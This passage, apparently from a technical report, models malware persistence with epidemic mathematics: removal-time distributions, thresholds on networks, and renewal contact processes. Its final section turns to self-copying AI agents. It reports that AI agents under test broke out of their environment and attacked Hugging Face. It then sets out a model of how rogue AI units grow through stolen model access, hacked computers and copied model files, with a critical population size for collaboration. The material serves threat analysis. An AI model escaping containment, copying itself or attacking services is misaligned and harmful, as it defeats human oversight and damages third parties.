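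The paper also shows that, in the steady state, the ages of current infections have density S(t)/E[T] and average E[T²]/(2E[T]). In the 90/10 example, the average age is 83 days, although the average infection lasts 10 days, because 91% of the infections present at any moment are long ones. Surveying infected machines and using the average age of their infections as the mean removal time would overestimate R0 eightfold in this example. With a power-law tail whose exponent is between 1 and 2, the mean removal time is finite but the average age of current infections is infinite.

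These results assume that an infection keeps transmitting for as long as it lasts. If an infected machine runs out of new targets or a firewall cuts it off, it transmits less, and R0 falls even though the machine is still infected. If every infection in the 90/10 example stopped transmitting after 30 days, the long infections would transmit for only 26 days on average, and R0 would drop from 2 to 0.69. For malware whose infection durations have a heavy tail, researchers therefore need to know both how many old infections there are and whether they still spread.

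### Prevalence when the duration belongs to the machine

So far, each infection's duration has been random and independent of the machine's earlier infections. If long infections come from neglected machines, the same machines will be slow to lose the infection every time. Suppose that 10% of machines take 91 days on average and the other 90% take one day. R0 is still 2, because early in the outbreak 10% of new infections are on slow machines. The growth rate and the chance of early extinction don't change either.

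Prevalence does change. A clean machine becomes infected at a rate of βi. If its mean removal time is T, new infections and removals balance when βi(1 − p) = p/T, where p is the share of time the machine is infected. This gives p = βiT/(1 + βiT). Averaging over the two groups gives

i = 0.9 × 0.2i/(1 + 0.2i) + 0.1 × 18.2i/(1 + 18.2i).

The solution is i = 6.7%, compared with 50% when each infection gets a new duration. About 55% of the slow machines are infected at any time, but only 1.3% of the fast ones. The total is lower because slow machines are only a tenth of the population, and much of the transmission to them reaches machines that are already infected.

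Replacing 1 − q with i in the equation for q gives the equation for i, so in this model the prevalence equals the chance that one new infection starts a lasting outbreak. The table shows how the results under the two assumptions diverge as β rises.

| Transmission rate per day | R0 | Prevalence, new duration at each infection | Prevalence, duration fixed by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
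| 0.15 | 1.5 | 33% | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 31% |

The threshold is the same in both columns, so a low prevalence does not show that R0 is only slightly above 1. If 6.7% of machines are infected, a modeller who uses i = 1 − 1/R0 will estimate R0 as 1.07.

Measuring durations in the steady state gives the same wrong answer for R0. Slow machines are usually infected already, so only 4.8% of new infections land on them, and the average new infection lasts 5.4 days instead of 10. Multiplying by β gives 1.07 again. That is the average number of machines each infection would infect if every machine it reached were clean and the current pattern of targets stayed the same. R0 is the average number infected by an infection that arrives in a clean population.

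Neglected machines may also be easier to infect, for example when a worm exploits an old flaw. If the slow machines were twice as easy to infect and nothing else changed, R0 would rise from 2 to 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 91), or about 3.8. Calculating R0 therefore requires averaging removal times over the machines that new infections reach, which may not be typical of all machines.

In the SIR model, no machine is infected twice, so it makes no difference whether infection duration is fixed for each machine or drawn anew for each infection. Let z be the share of machines that a large outbreak eventually infects. Each infected machine makes R0 infection attempts on average, each on a random machine, so a machine receives zR0 attempts on average and receives none with probability exp(−zR0). The share z therefore satisfies 1 − z = exp(−zR0), which gives 80% for R0 = 2. Large outbreaks reach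 this share with both exponential durations and the 90/10 mixture, but they take much longer with the mixture.

### How long an endemic infection lasts

The expected wait until an SIS infection dies out by chance, starting from the steady level, grows exponentially with the number of machines N. Clancy (2017), in *Persistence time of SIS infections in heterogeneous populations and networks*, gives it as approximately

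(C/√N) × exp(AN), with A = 1/R0 − 1 + ln R0,

measured in mean removal times. The constant A is the same for every distribution of removal times, provided that each infection gets a new duration. Only C depends on the distribution. For R0 = 2, A is 0.193. With exponential removal times, C is R0√(2π)/(R0 − 1)², or 5.0, and an infection on 100 machines with a mean removal time of 10 days would last over three million years.

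Ball and colleagues found a related result: outbreaks that start from a single infection have the same average length, counting those that die out at once, for all distributions of infection length with the same mean. In the example, the 90/10 mixture takes off 7.5 times less often than the exponential, so the outbreaks that do take off must last 7.5 times longer on average. For a network of any size, neither difference matters in practice.

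Fixed differences between machines matter more. Clancy shows that the more machines differ in how easily they catch or pass on an infection, the shorter its expected lifetime. His model gives every machine the same removal rate, but a rough calculation suggests that differences in removal have a similar effect. On a network of 100 machines with ten slow ones, the infection survives mainly on those ten. While the other slow machines are clean, an infected one infects 2.2 of them on average, directly or through short infections on fast machines. With N = 10, R0 = 2.2 and a removal time of 91 days, Clancy's formula gives an expected lifetime of about three and a half years. The formula is meant for large N, so this is only an estimate, but it is far shorter than three million years. With 10,000 machines, a thousand of them slow, the infection would again last far longer than anyone could wait.

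### Leftover infections below the threshold

If R0 is below 1, an outbreak can't sustain itself, but that does not mean it disappears quickly. One initial infection leads to R0 further infections on average, those lead to R0² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R0) including the first. Ball and colleagues show that the average time until the last infection ends is also independent of the shape of the distribution:

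−ln(1 − R0)/R0 mean removal times.

With R0 = 0.5 and a mean removal time of 10 days, the average outbreak has two infections in total and lasts 14 days. If removal times have a heavy tail, the average can be 14 days even though most outbreaks end within days and a few last for years.

Let m(t) be the expected number of infections present t days after a single one began. The first infection may still be there, and each machine that it infected u days after the start has begun its own outbreak, so

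m(t) = S(t) + β ∫ S(u) m(t − u) du, with u running from 0 to t.

If S(t) has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for large t

m(t) ≈ S(t)/(1 − R0)².

The formula contains 1/(1 − R0) twice, for different reasons. One factor is the average number of infections in the outbreak. Nearly all of them begin early, and each has a chance of about S(t) of lasting until time t. The other factor arises because an infection that lasts that long keeps infecting other machines, which start small outbreaks that soon end. At any moment there are R0/(1 − R0) of these recent infections for each old one, so the total per old infection, including itself, is 1/(1 − R0).

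The table starts with a million infections and uses a β of 0.05 per day. All three distributions have a mean of 10 days, so R0 is 0.5. The power law is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10)², with a tail exponent of 2.

| Time since the start | Exponential | 90% short, 10% long | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | 13,400 | 3,400 |
| 5 years | none | 3 | 130 |
| 10 years | none | none | 31 |

The formula gives 2,800 for the power law after one year, about a sixth too low, and is within 5% after ten years. It doesn't apply to the 90/10 mixture, which eventually declines exponentially, halving every 120 days compared with every 14 days for the single exponential. The mixture has more infections left than the power law after one year but far fewer after five. Uneven removal alone can therefore keep a worm with an R0 of 0.5 on thousands of machines for a year, but only a heavy tail keeps some of them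 infected for a decade.

These leftovers can look like an endemic infection. In a contained outbreak, the count always falls in the long run, but with the power law it falls by only 30% between the fifth and sixth years and by 17% between the tenth and eleventh, which is easy to miss in noisy counts. Finding new infections doesn't show that the infection is endemic either, because with R0 at 0.5, about half of the infections present in the later years are recent ones that the old infections caused.

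If an infection is endemic, defenders can turn a stable number of infected machines into a falling one by cutting transmission enough to bring R0 below 1. If it is already contained and has a heavy tail, blocking all further transmission removes the factor 1/(1 − R0)² from the number of leftover infections. In the example, this cuts them by three quarters, but the rest disappear as slowly as before. Only faster removal from the machines that take longest to clean would shorten the tail.

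More infections also remain after containment if the malware or AI was endemic than if it caused only a short outbreak, because many of the endemic infections are already old. Tang and colleagues' density of ages implies that the share of these infections lasting another t days is the area under S beyond t, divided by E[T]. For the power law in the table, this share is 1/(1 + t/10), so the tail exponent is 1 instead of 2. If transmission stopped, 2.7% of the infections would remain after a year and 0.3% after ten years. If all the infections had been new when transmission stopped, the shares would be 0.07% and 0.0007%.

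### Cutting off the tail

In practice the retirement of machines keeps the mean removal time finite, but how much the cutoff matters depends on the tail exponent. Suppose that every infection lasts at least a day, that S(t) = t^(−α) after that, and that owners retire infected machines c days after infection. For α = 1/2, the mean is

E[T] = 1 + ∫ t^(−1/2) dt = 2√c − 1 days, with t running from 1 to c.

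If machines are retired after ten years, c is 3,650 and the mean is about 120 days. The median is 4 days, since 4^(−1/2) = 1/2. Only 1.7% of infections last the full ten years, but the time machines spend infected after the first year of an infection accounts for 69% of the mean.

| Machines retired after | Mean, α = 0.5 | Mean, α = 1 | Mean, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 days | 6.9 days | 2.9 days |
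| 5 years | 84 days | 8.5 days | 3.0 days |
| 10 years | 120 days | 9.2 days | 3.0 days |
| 20 years | 170 days | 9.9 days | 3.0 days |

The cutoff hardly affects the mean when the exponent is 1.5, and it has a small effect when the exponent is 1. When the exponent is 0.5, the mean and therefore R0 depend mostly on how long people keep their machines. Even then, the mean grows only with the square root of the cutoff, so retiring machines after five years instead of ten lowers R0 by about 30%.

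The ten-year cutoff assumes that every machine is new when it becomes infected. If infections hit machines at random points in a ten-year life, the mean falls to about 80 days. *Global stability of an SIS epidemic model with a finite infectious period* (2017) combines a maximum duration with a constant death rate for hosts, which is another way to represent retirement. If owners replaced machines at a constant rate, once every ten years on average, with no maximum duration, the mean would be 106 days. The mean depends much less on how retirement is modelled than on whether the model includes the long tail. A modeller who knew only the median of 4 days and assumed an exponential distribution would get a mean of 5.8 days.

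A long mean infection time lowers the threshold, but the malware can still spread slowly. With the ten-year cutoff, R0 is 2 if an infected machine infects another one about every 60 days. The exponential distribution with the same median would give an R0 of 0.1. The growth equation gives a growth rate of 0.08% per day, so the number of infections doubles about every 2.3 years, and a single introduction takes off only 5% of the time. In 2.3 years, many vulnerable machines would be patched or replaced, which lowers R0 before the outbreak can get large. When R0 is above 1 mostly because some infections last for years, it is a poor guide to whether a new outbreak will spread.

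## Thresholds on networks and with infinite mean removal time

When every machine can reach every other, a machine that stays infected for years can keep infecting new ones. If each machine has only a few connections, a machine that stays infected soon runs out of targets. The mean removal time alone then no longer determines the threshold, which also depends on whether cleaned machines can be reinfected and whether well-connected machines stay infected longest.

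### The chance that a connection transmits

On a network, β is the transmission rate along a single connection. In the SIR model a machine can infect each neighbour only once. An infection that lasts T days fails to cross a given connection with probability exp(−βT), so on average it crosses with probability

p = 1 − E[exp(−βT)].

Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derived this formula for any distribution of removal times. *On the numerical study of percolation and epidemic critical properties in networks* (2016) gives the two simplest cases. If every infection lasts exactly T days, p is 1 − exp(−βT), and if the removal rate is a constant γ, p is β/(β + γ).

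Suppose β is 0.1 per day, the mean removal time is 10 days, and each machine has four connections. An infected machine caught the infection through one connection and can pass it on through the other three, so it infects 3p machines on average. The infection can spread widely only if p is above 1/3. The table uses the same mix of 90% short and 10% long infections as before.

| Removal times, all with a mean of 10 days | p | New infections per infection | β needed to reach the threshold |
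|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 days | 0.63 | 1.9 | 0.041 per day |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.050 per day |
| 90% short, 10% long | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 per day |

The infection spreads if removal times are fixed or exponential, but dies out with the mix of short and long infections. To spread with the mix, it would need a transmission rate about seven times the rate it needs with exponential removal times. A short infection crosses a connection 9% of the time and a long one 90% of the time, for an average of 17% across the mix. The long infections make about nine attempts on each neighbour, but can infect each one only once. For a given mean removal time, p is highest when all infections last equally long, because each extra day adds less to the chance of transmission than the day before.

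A heavy tail therefore doesn't remove the threshold in the SIR model on a sparse network. For example, the power law S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10) has an infinite mean and a median of 10 days. With β at 0.1 per day, p is 0.60 for this power law and 0.59 for an exponential with the same median. With three onward connections, the threshold value of β is 0.025 per day for the power law and 0.035 for the exponential. As β falls towards zero, p falls towards the share of infections that never end, so the threshold here is zero only if more than a third of infections last forever.

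Uneven connectivity lowers the threshold even if the average number of connections stays the same. Newman shows that an outbreak needs p to exceed

E[k] / E[k(k − 1)],

where k is the number of connections a machine has. Infections reach well-connected machines more often, in proportion to k. If 90% of machines have two connections and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but a newly infected machine has 12 onward connections on average. The threshold for p falls to 0.083, and the mix of short and long infections now spreads.

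Newman also assumed that each connection transmits independently with probability p. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that this gives the wrong chance of a large outbreak when removal times vary, because a long infection tends to spread across all of a machine's connections and a short one across none. With exponential removal, β = 0.1 and four connections per machine, assuming independence gives a single infection an 85% chance of starting a large outbreak, but the real chance is 66%. The threshold is unaffected, since the average number of new infections is 3p either way.

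### Repeated infection in the SIS model

In the SIS model a cleaned machine can catch the infection again, so a long infection can keep reinfecting the same neighbours. With β at 0.1 per day, a 91-day infection infects a given neighbour about six times on average, compared with 0.9 times in the SIR model, if nothing else infects that neighbour. Averaged over the 90/10 mix, each infection causes 0.67 infections per connection instead of 0.17, or 2.0 instead of 0.52 over three onward connections. The 2.0 figure is somewhat too high, because when a neighbour is infected a second time, some of its own neighbours are still infected. But the difference explains why the mix can persist in the SIS model at a transmission rate far too low for it to persist in the SIR model.

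A machine can also pass the infection back to the machine it came from. *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks* (Parshani, Carmi and Havlin, 2009) calculates how often this happens when every infection lasts equally long. If machine A infects machine B after s days, B's infection outlasts A's by s days, and B can reinfect A only in that time. Other neighbours may also reinfect A before B does. On random networks with four connections per machine on average, an infection can spread in the SIR model only if p, the probability that an infected machine infects a given neighbour before removal, is above 0.25. For the SIS model, a simpler calculation that treats A like any other neighbour gives a threshold of 0.20. The correct value for long infections is about 0.226, and simulations agreed with it.

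That calculation leaves out the effect of machines that stay infected for a long time. A can infect its neighbour B twice during one infection only if removal times differ, because if all infections last equally long, B is still infected when A's infection ends.

### Different removal rates on a network

De Arruda, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the distribution of recovery rates on disease spreading*, worked out the SIS threshold when each machine i has its own constant removal rate γᵢ. They start from an equation for the probability yᵢ that machine i is infected:

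dyᵢ/dt = −γᵢyᵢ + β(1 − yᵢ) × (sum of yⱼ over the neighbours of i).

The equation assumes that the infection states of neighbouring machines are statistically independent. Near the threshold all the yᵢ are small, so 1 − yᵢ is close to 1 and the equations are approximately linear. The team builds a matrix with the entry 1/γᵢ in row i for each neighbour of machine i and zeros elsewhere. β times each nonzero entry is the mean number of infection attempts along one connection during one infection of machine i. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a vector eventually grows each time it is multiplied by the matrix. The infection persists if β times this eigenvalue is above 1.

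To test the formula, the team simulated 100,000 machines with about ten random connections each. They drew the removal rates from an inverse-gamma distribution, in which the removal times 1/γ follow a gamma distribution, and kept the average rate at 1. With equal rates the threshold would be close to 0.1. The threshold fell towards zero as the variance of the rates increased, and the formula predicted the simulated thresholds well. It also predicted them well on a network of online messages between students at the University of California, Irvine, and on a network of airline routes.

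With equal rates, this kind of calculation always puts the threshold too low, so a defender who relies on it errs on the side of caution. De Arruda and colleagues found that this is no longer guaranteed when machines have different removal rates and the calculation uses their average. The calculated threshold can then be above the real one, and an infection classed as harmless may persist. Using the average also underestimates R0 when every machine can reach every other.

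The variance of the rates doesn't fully determine how far the threshold falls, although the team links the two. With an inverse-gamma distribution and an average rate of 1, the mean removal time is a/(a − 1), where a is the shape parameter. At a = 2 the variance of the rates is infinite, but the mean removal time is only twice what it would be if all machines had the same rate. Most of that variance comes from a few machines that lose infections extremely fast. Slow machines affect the threshold much more, and two distributions with the same variance can contain very different numbers of them.

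It also matters which machines are slow. Consider again a network where 90% of machines have two connections and 10% have 22. Let 10% of machines take 91 days on average to lose an infection and the rest one day, so that the mean is 10 days. If an infected machine's attempts always reached fresh neighbours, the threshold would be

β = E[k] / E[k²T],

with T standing for each machine's mean removal time.

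| Which machines take 91 days | β at the threshold | Attempts on each neighbour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% with 22 connections | 0.0009 per day | One every 1,100 days |
| A random 10% | 0.0077 per day | One every 130 days |
| A ninth of those with two connections | 0.045 per day | One every 22 days |

The threshold differs by a factor of 50 between the best and worst cases, although the network and the distribution of removal times are the same. The real gap is probably wider, because when the slow machines have only two neighbours, they make about four attempts on each neighbour during an infection, and many of those attempts hit a machine that is already infected.

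De Arruda and colleagues simulated a network with a power-law distribution of connections and made each machine's removal rate proportional to its number of connections. A machine with 1,000 connections then loses an infection 1,000 times as fast as a machine with one, so it infects no more neighbours per infection. With equal removal rates, the threshold on these networks falls to zero as the network grows, but with the adjusted rates it seemed to stay above zero in simulations. They also took a network with fairly even connections and divided each machine's removal rate by a random number from a power law. With a power-law exponent of 2.1, the threshold seemed to fall to zero as the network grew, but with 2.7 and 3.5 it did not.

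Both patterns are plausible for malware. Administrators watch busy servers closely, so well-connected machines may be cleaned quickly, while home computers behind a router may stay infected for years but can reach few others. However, the old Windows systems in hospitals and factories where Conficker lingered often share a network with hundreds of other machines. The infection studies described earlier didn't measure how many others each infected machine could reach, so they don't show which pattern is more common.

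### The renewal contact process

An infinite mean removal time makes the threshold zero when every machine can reach every other, but not in the SIR model on a sparse network, as the power-law example showed. For the SIS case on a network, *Contact process under renewals I* (Fontes, Marchetti and colleagues, 2018) introduced a variant called the renewal contact process.

Machines sit on a line or grid and infect their immediate neighbours at a constant rate β. Each machine has its own cure times, separated by random gaps drawn from the same distribution. An infected machine becomes clean at its next cure time, and cure times have no effect on a clean machine. If a machine's cure times are days 3, 40, 41 and 900, an infection that arrives on day 10 lasts 30 days, and one that arrives on day 50 lasts 850. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, this is the ordinary SIS model.

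Fontes and colleagues proved that the threshold is zero if the gaps have a fairly regular tail that is heavier than a power law with some exponent below 1. An infection that starts on one machine then has some chance of lasting forever for any positive β. The proof requires the tail to be regular in two ways. First, when gap lengths are divided into bands, each a fixed number of times longer than the one before, the probability of a gap can't drop too sharply from one band to the next. Second, t times the chance of a gap somewhat longer than t must be at least a fixed fraction of the average gap, calculated without the gaps longer than t. Ordinary power laws with exponents between 0 and 1 meet both conditions. The result holds on any infinite connected network, and on a line it holds even if the infection can spread in only one direction.

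The reason is that cure times become rarer as time passes. Suppose the chance that a gap between cure times is longer than t days is t^(−1/2). A machine then has about a 1% chance of having a cure time on day 1,000 and a 0.1% chance on day 100,000. At any late date, a machine is probably in a gap about as long as the time since the process began. The chance of no cure time between day 1,000 and day 2,000 is about 50%, and so is the chance of none between day 1,000,000 and day 2,000,000. If the gaps were exponential with a mean of 10 days, the chance of none between day 1,000 and day 2,000 would be about 10⁻⁴³.

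An infection with a low β is likely to die out early, when cure times are still frequent, but it has some chance of surviving until they become rare. After that, each infected machine usually has time to infect its neighbours before its next cure time, and the infection reaches machines with longer and longer gaps between cure times. Mathematicians call this tunnelling.

In *Renewal Contact Processes*, Fontes, Mountford and colleagues (2021) found that, in the long run and under the same conditions, either the infection dies out or the chance that any given machine is infected approaches 100%. They describe the infected machines as a solid, growing block in which cures become ever rarer and infected neighbours quickly reinfect any machine that is cured. For gaps with a tail exponent below 1/2, the chance that a machine is infected is close to 1 − exp(−2dβY), where d is the grid's number of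 dimensions, 2d is the number of neighbours each machine has, and Y is the time since the machine's last cure time. For exponents above 1/2, the formula sometimes gives too high a chance.

The threshold is above zero if the tail is light enough. Fontes, Mountford and Vares (2019), in *Contact process under renewals II*, proved this for gaps with a finite variance, on grids of any dimension and on other networks with a limit on the number of connections per machine. They also proved it for a line of machines if the tail exponent is above 1 and the chance of a cure falls steadily with the time since the last one. The 2021 paper removed most of these restrictions. Its condition is that the mean of

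x exp(θ√(ln x))

is finite, where x is the length of a gap and θ is a constant above √(8d ln 2). The factor multiplying x eventually grows more slowly than any power of x, so the condition asks for slightly more than a finite mean. Every power law with a tail exponent above 1 satisfies it.

When the exponent is exactly 1, the threshold depends on the details of the distribution. The 2021 paper gives an example with a zero threshold and shows that other distributions with exponent 1 have a positive one. It calls it tempting to conjecture that the threshold is positive exactly when the mean gap is finite, but reports neither a proof nor a counterexample.

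A positive threshold is useful only if some transmission rate exceeds it. If every gap has exactly the same length and all machines start together, they all become clean at the same time and the infection ends whatever β is, as when a company wipes every machine on the same night. De Carvalho and de Lima (2026), in *Improved Survival Results for the One-Dimensional Renewal Contact Process*, proved that on a line, a high enough β lets the infection survive whenever no single gap length has positive probability. The same holds when all gaps are multiples of a fixed unit, such as a day, provided that they vary. The line is the hardest case for survival because an infection there has to pass through the same machines repeatedly, while on a larger grid it can take a new route.

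### How few machines are enough

An ordinary SIS infection on a finite network always dies out eventually. With heavy-tailed gaps this need not happen, even on a handful of machines. Fontes, Gomes and Sanchis (2019), in *Contact Process Under Heavy-Tailed Renewals on Finite Graphs*, considered n connected machines whose gaps have a tail exponent α between 1/2 and 1. They proved that the infection dies out at any transmission rate if

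n < 2 + (2α − 1)/((1 − α)(2 − α)),

and that it can survive forever at any positive transmission rate if

n > 1/(1 − α).

When α is 0.75, the two bounds are 3.6 and 4. Three machines therefore always lose the infection, however fast it spreads between them. With five machines, the infection can last forever no matter how slowly it spreads. The theorem doesn't settle the case of four machines, but its bounds never leave more than one size undecided. For exponents of 1/2 and below, the paper gives sizes at which the infection can survive if the gaps meet extra regularity conditions.

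| Tail exponent of the gaps | Infection always dies out | Infection can last forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 machine | 2 or more |
| 0.5 | 1 machine | 3 or more |
| 0.75 | Up to 3 machines | 5 or more |
| 0.9 | Up to 9 machines | 11 or more |

The infection ends only if all the machines have cure times so close together that none can reinfect another in between. Late in the infection, the chance that a given machine has a cure time on day t falls like t^(−(1−α)), so the chance that all n machines have one on the same day falls like t^(−n(1−α)). With α at 0.75 and five machines, this is t^(−1.25). The sum of these chances over all future days is finite, so the expected number of such days still to come shrinks to zero as the infection ages. With three machines the chance falls like t^(−0.75), the sum is infinite, and such days keep occurring. With four machines it falls like 1/t, which is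 the borderline case.

Tail exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 are also close to those Maillart and colleagues measured for browser updates. Taken literally, the theorem implies that two or three computers whose users are the slowest kind of updaters could pass an infection back and forth forever.

### When the clock starts

In the renewal contact process, each machine's removal clock runs whether or not the machine is infected, whereas in the previous section's models it starts at infection. The same distribution can therefore give very different infection times in the two kinds of model.

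If the owner of a computer wipes it every 30 days, an infection that arrives on a random day lasts 15 days on average. If the owner instead wiped the computer 30 days after each infection, every infection would last 30 days. When the gaps between wipes are regular, wiping on a fixed schedule halves the average infection time compared with waiting the same gap after each infection.

Irregular gaps have the opposite effect. If the gaps follow the 90/10 mix, with an average of 10 days, long gaps take up 91% of all the time. An infection that arrives on a random day therefore usually lands in a long gap, and the average infection lasts 83 days. If every machine can reach every other and an infected machine makes 0.2 infection attempts per day in total, R0 is about 17, compared with 2 when the clock starts at infection.

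The tail also becomes heavier: if gaps have a tail exponent α above 1, the durations of infections that arrive at random times have an exponent of α − 1. When α is 1.5, the mean gap is finite but the mean infection time is infinite. The threshold would then be zero if every machine could reach every other. On a grid it is positive, according to the 2021 theorem, because a long infection has only a few neighbours to infect. Inferring anything about the threshold from a measured tail exponent therefore requires knowing both the shape of the network and the type of clock.

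Many infections end because of events that happen on a machine's own schedule, such as monthly updates that carry a removal tool, restarts that clear Mirai from a device's memory, reinstallations of Windows and the replacement of old computers. If a user puts off all updates for a year, every infection that arrives during that year can last a long time. Other removals are responses to the infection itself, such as a notice from an internet provider, a quarantine, an antivirus alert, or an owner noticing that the computer has become slow. A clock that starts at infection is a better model for these, and the removal time includes the delay before the provider detects the infection.

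Most machines are subject to both scheduled updates and a steady process of detection and cleanup, and the infection ends when either one removes it. If notices end 5% of infections per day, an infection has about a one in 100 million chance of surviving them for a year, so long gaps between updates hardly matter. The zero-threshold theorems apply only to machines without a steady process of detection and cleanup.

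### A zero threshold and the retirement of machines

Every real machine is retired at some point, which puts an upper limit on the gaps. Gaps with an upper limit have a finite variance, so the threshold is positive. The proof by Fontes and colleagues from 2019 also gives a value below which the infection certainly dies out. An infection can't last longer than the gap in which it begins. If the gap that covers any given date has a mean length of at most C days, an infected machine makes at most 2dβC infection attempts on average. The infection dies out if this is below 1, which means that

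β < 1/(2dC).

If owners retire machines after ten years, C is at most 3,650 days. On a two-dimensional grid, where each machine has four neighbours, the infection is certain to die out if β is below 1/14,600 per day, or one attempt on each neighbour every 40 years. The actual threshold may be much higher, because the proof includes attempts on neighbours that are already infected. But the proof doesn't show that malware spreading at a noticeable speed will die out.

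So where the mathematics gives a threshold of zero, the threshold for real machines depends mainly on how long people keep them, as R0 did in the earlier example with a tail exponent of 0.5.

Tunnelling also needs a lot of time, because it relies on gaps about as long as the time since the outbreak began. If machines are retired after ten years, the gaps stop growing at that point. A worm that tries to infect each neighbour once every two years might stay above the threshold, but it would take years to move a few steps across the grid. By then owners would have patched or replaced many of the machines it needs. With limited gaps, the five machines that could stay infected forever in the theorem would also eventually lose the infection, because sooner or later all their cure times would fall close together.

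### Uneven connectivity as a rival explanation

Besides long removal times, differences in connectivity have been proposed to explain why some malware persists at low levels. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) gave this explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, noting that many computer viruses survived for a long time while infecting only a tiny share of machines. In the standard SIS model, this would require every virus to have a transmission rate only just above the threshold. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* calls this very unlikely, since viruses that last so long should have rates well above the threshold and a high prevalence.

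Their solution was a scale-free network, in which the number of connections per machine follows a power law. Most machines have few connections and a few hubs have a great many. On the random networks they studied, the approximate SIS threshold is

β = γE[k] / E[k²].

If the number of connections k follows a power law with exponent 3 or less, E[k²] grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold falls to zero. A heavy tail in removal times has the same effect, because the threshold depends on the product of E[k²] and the mean removal time.

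The two researchers simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines with six connections on average and found no threshold. For low transmission rates the prevalence was approximately

2 exp(−γ/(3β)).

If β/γ is 0.05, 0.25% of machines stay infected on the scale-free network. If every machine had six connections instead, the threshold would be about 0.17 and the infection would die out. On the scale-free network, a wide range of transmission rates leads to low but lasting prevalence, so a virus does not need a finely tuned rate to persist at a low level.

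They used monthly reports from the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000, covering 814 viruses, and calculated the share of strains still being reported at each time after they first appeared. Many disappeared within two months. After that the share declined exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot-sector and macro viruses and about seven months for viruses in program files. Antivirus software could usually remove a new virus within days or weeks of the first report.

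These figures measure how long strains survived, not how long machines stayed infected. A strain counts as surviving as long as anyone still reports it. One that lasts 14 months may move between thousands of machines that each lose it within days, or it may stay on a few machines that nobody cleans. An exponential decline in strains therefore doesn't show whether removal times are exponential.

The sample also leaves out the longest-lived strains. The researchers counted only strains that appeared and disappeared within the four years, which excluded any strain still around in March 2000. Dropping unfinished cases shortens the estimated lifetimes, as it does in studies of infected machines, and can make a heavy tail look exponential.

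The low prevalence doesn't require hubs either. If 10% of machines take much longer than the rest to lose each infection, prevalence can be under 7% with an R0 of 2, as the previous section calculated, even when every machine can reach every other. Both explanations predict a small, lasting group of infected machines over a wide range of transmission rates, but uneven connectivity concentrates infections on the best-connected machines, while uneven removal concentrates them on neglected ones. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker's hosts were slow to replace old versions of Windows, which favours neglect in that case, although a neglected machine on a company network may also be well connected.

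The two researchers argued that strains of all types probably spread over networks like the internet's, because they all showed the same pattern. But users who were equally slow to remove every type of virus could also have produced that pattern. The argument also fits email viruses better than worms like Code Red and Conficker, which tried addresses across the whole internet and so did not depend on a network of personal contacts.

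Later work found exceptions to the zero threshold on scale-free networks. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* reports that networks whose machines form tight clusters, as parts of the internet do, can have a positive threshold despite having hubs. Parshani and colleagues point out that a finite network has a largest hub, so its threshold is never exactly zero.

Physicists also expected temporary immunity to produce a positive threshold on networks where the number of connections per node follows a power law with an exponent above 3. In the SIS model, a hub and its neighbours can keep an infection going by themselves. If β/γ is 0.1, a hub with 1,000 neighbours infects nearly 100 of them during one infection. About half of those are still infected when the hub becomes clean, and together they make about five attempts to reinfect it. If the hub is immune for a while after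 each infection, most of these attempts fail.

He, Dhara and Mukherjee (2026), in *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power–Law Networks*, proved this expectation wrong for very large networks. With temporary immunity, a single hub loses the infection fairly quickly. But a hub whose neighbours include many other hubs can keep it, because at any time some of those hubs are infected or susceptible while others are immune. The result covers random networks of n machines with a power-law exponent above 2, at any positive transmission rate. An infection that starts on all machines lasts longer than exp(n^(1−δ)), for any δ between 0 and 1, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

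The proof assumes a constant removal rate, so a zero threshold on a network with hubs doesn't require slow or heavy-tailed removal. A virus could therefore last for years on a network even if each machine loses it within days. Researchers can't tell this case apart from long infections on neglected machines using strain lifetimes and infection counts. They would need to follow individual machines, as the Delft studies did, and also record how many others each one can reach.

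## Removal in models of self-copying AI agents

Models of self-copying AI count running copies rather than infected machines, but growth still depends on whether copies are added faster than they are lost, and modellers have so far kept the constant removal rate. Crawley and Tanaka published such a model in *Ecology of AI Agents* in October 2026, partly in response to an incident that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

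### Units, additions and losses

Crawley and Tanaka count units, which they define as active AI systems that can help add further units. Copying a model's files to another computer doesn't add a unit until the copy is running and able to help. An agent and the subagents it directs count as one unit. New units can come from stolen access to a commercial model, a freely downloadable model running on a hacked computer, a company's own model files copied elsewhere, or an existing agent that joins in. Units disappear when they run out of computing budget, lose access to their resources, or are shut down.

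The model measures time in intervals of length τ, the average duration of one attempt to add units. Each unit's attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of existing units disappears in each interval. The number of units N then follows

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

so the population grows if q is above μ/κ. If κ is 2.5 and μ is 0.5, q has to exceed 0.20. A unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq units in each, which means that R0 = κq/μ. The size of the population makes no difference.

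Size matters once the units collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a fixed factor and resolves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of the work done. If N units divide the work between them, the probability that their joint attempt succeeds is

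p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−g),

where p_ref is the success rate measured with N_ref units. The exponent g is the collaboration gain, which Crawley and Tanaka call β. A successful joint attempt adds κN units, so the population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. That happens above a critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g).

In their example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, μ/κ is 0.20 and g is 0.035. A population of 16 declines, but any population above about 463 grows, even though its individual units are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

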